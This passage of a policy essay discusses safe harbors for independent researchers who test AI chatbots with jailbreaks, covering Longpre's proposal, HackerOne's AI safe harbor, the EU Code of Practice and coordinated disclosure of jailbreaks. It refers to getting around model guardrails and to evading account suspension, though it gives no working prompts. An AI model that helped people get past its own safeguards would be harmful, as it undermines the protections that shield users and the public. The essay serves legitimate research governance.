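The technical safe harbor is riskier. Finding a strong jailbreak takes many attempts, and suspending accounts is one way a company makes those attempts harder. An attacker with a protected account could keep trying for weeks. They might find a working method and move to another account to use it before the company had reviewed their conduct.

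Companies also can't easily judge people's conduct from what they see on their own chat services. Even when a company can confirm that someone disclosed a jailbreak, it can't check whether they also sold it. The hacker who reported flaws to two companies for rewards while extorting both would have looked like an exemplary researcher to anyone who saw only the reports.

Advance registration deals with much of this problem. A criminal would have to invent a research plan, persuade a university to support it, and then follow it while the company watched. Some might steal a real researcher's account, but the university would have a strong reason to watch for that. The company also wouldn't have to lower its guardrails. A technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account from suspension when a test succeeds, and the classifiers can keep blocking every prompt they catch.

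Companies could therefore safely offer the legal promise to everyone, since it protects only people who behave well. They have good reason to limit the technical promise to people who register, provided that someone without a university post can realistically do so.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal needed more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about the risks of misuse. Both sides can now only guess how many registered researchers would abuse their status, but a trial with a few hundred of them would show how many did.

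### Who has adopted any of it

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its existing safe harbor in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues called this the closest any of the seven companies had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope unclear. The extension is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current ban on unsolicited safety testing, so a researcher would want OpenAI to confirm in writing which one applies.

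The campaign then turned to lawmakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne launched a standard promise that any company running a bounty program on its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it was meant to build on earlier efforts, including the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research.

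A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorized. It agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. It also waives, "on a limited basis", any terms of service that would interfere with the research. If someone else sues, the company will confirm on request that the researcher acted in good faith.

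The definition of research is broader than the Justice Department's because it covers an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw or vulnerability. A test for biased answers should therefore qualify more easily. Researchers may not count as acting in good faith if they hold back a finding until the company pays, steal sensitive data or copy the model to build a competitor.

HackerOne's guidance for companies, *Safe Harbor*, also addresses the problem of sole discretion. It advises that neither side should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that a company should not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to accepted standards in security research. This guidance would have given Anthropic and Cathedral a starting point, but it doesn't say who makes the final decision.

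The HackerOne statement comes close to Longpre's legal safe harbor but only partly provides the technical one. A company that has waived its terms has little reason to close an account for breaking them, but the statement doesn't expressly promise to keep the account open. The statement also covers only the systems of the company that adopts it, so a researcher who tries the same prompt on chatbots from five companies needs all five to have adopted it.

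Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Anthropic uses HackerOne for its bounties, but its May 2026 security policy was not marked as having the AI safe harbor. The older disclosure program that the policy replaced was not marked as having it either, though it did have HackerOne's standard protection for ordinary security research, according to Anthropic's notice closing the program.

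The EU offers stronger protection to a smaller group of researchers. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to those models. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

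The ban on technical retaliation is very close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. But each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so the code doesn't clearly protect a customer who starts testing without applying. European regulators oversee the commitment, and a researcher probably could not sue a company for breaking it.

Two American measures from 2025 focus on insiders. California's SB 53 prohibits large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities and other dangers. Neither would protect an outside researcher, such as a student with a $20 subscription. The Copyright Office also rejected the exemption that AI researchers wanted.

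### Disclosing a flaw that is also a tool

Most of these schemes require coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company about a flaw, gives it time to respond, and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication forever and would have less reason to hurry. For ordinary software, the deadlines are getting shorter. Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic's deadline for serious software bugs will fall to 30 days in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

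The same argument applies to jailbreaks, which others can also rediscover. Yet participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty need the company's consent to publish, however long ago they reported the problem.

Jailbreaks differ from software bugs in ways that make a fixed disclosure deadline awkward. A security researcher can usually warn people about a bug without giving them a program that exploits it. A jailbreak prompt is itself the exploit, and even a fairly general description may let a skilled reader reconstruct it. The researcher can leave out the exact wording, but then other researchers can't easily check the result.

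A jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. This is sensible, but each report gives more people a working jailbreak, and the companies may finish their fixes months apart. If the first company announces its fix, attackers may be prompted to try the method on the others. In 2025, Longpre and his co-authors proposed a shared center that would pass reports to every affected company, much as coordination centers already do for software.

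The hardest problem is deciding when a jailbreak has been fixed. A company that runs its own model can change the guardrails for all its customers at once, while a software maker has to wait for users to install an update. But the change may block one prompt and leave many variations working, and it doesn't affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Deadlines also work badly if nobody replies. On December 5, 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that the company was not answering emails about its mistakes. In July, the researcher and colleagues at SEI CERT, a long-established coordinator of software security reports, had described several ways around Claude's protections. The researcher said a jailbreak still worked. This is only the researcher's account, and Anthropic may consider the methods minor, but five months is a long time to wait without being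 told so.

Some people decide not to publish their jailbreaks. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, who had publicized the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 a month earlier, claimed to have a universal jailbreak but did not release it. If the claim was true, this was probably the responsible choice, because criminals could have used a universal prompt immediately. Withholding it also left the public unable to verify the claim.

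A researcher in that position could give the method to the developer and to a government testing body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. If the testers reproduced it, they could confirm publicly that it worked, say how serious it was, and keep the prompt private. The researcher would get credit, and the developer could not simply dismiss the finding. For less dangerous jailbreaks, the researcher could publish a description of the type of weakness after a fixed period, such as 90 days, and share the exact prompts only with other researchers who ask for them.

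### Which scheme fits the student

In variant A, Anthropic's biology bounty doesn't help the student, whose questions are about attacking software. If the model is Fable 5, its program is the natural choice. The student should ask whether submitting a jailbreak also excuses the testing behind it, and whether joining means giving up the right to publish. Publishing the paper after signing a non-disclosure agreement would turn a weak contract claim against the student into a strong one.

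Verified access would let the student see the answers without a jailbreak, but the student would still need permission to attack the guardrails. Approval as an evaluator under the European code would also protect the student's account and paper. A doctoral student is more likely to get verified access or evaluator approval if a supervisor or research group supports the application.

If the developer had adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor, the student could test from an ordinary account without applying. The developer would have promised not to sue under contract, hacking or copyright law, and a prosecutor would find it very hard to argue that the access was unauthorized. The student could still lose the account, and would have no protection for trying the prompt on another company's model.

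None of this helps the student much in variant B, because the developer has already told them to stop. The student might argue that the safe harbor waives the rule against second accounts, along with any other term that interferes with research, but this argument is weak because the safe harbor is a general promise to the public and the suspension is aimed at one person. HackerOne's advice against withdrawing protection retroactively would cover only the tests the student had already done. Under Longpre's plan the student would appeal, with the registration form as evidence, and could expect an answer in about a month.

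In variant C, no scheme protects the student, because the key belongs to another customer and the developer can't consent on that customer's behalf. Anthropic's security rules expressly forbid attacks that compromise other people's accounts, and taking the key would make it much harder to convince anyone that the rest of the project was done in good faith. If the student wants to use the key to save money, they could ask the developer for research credits instead.
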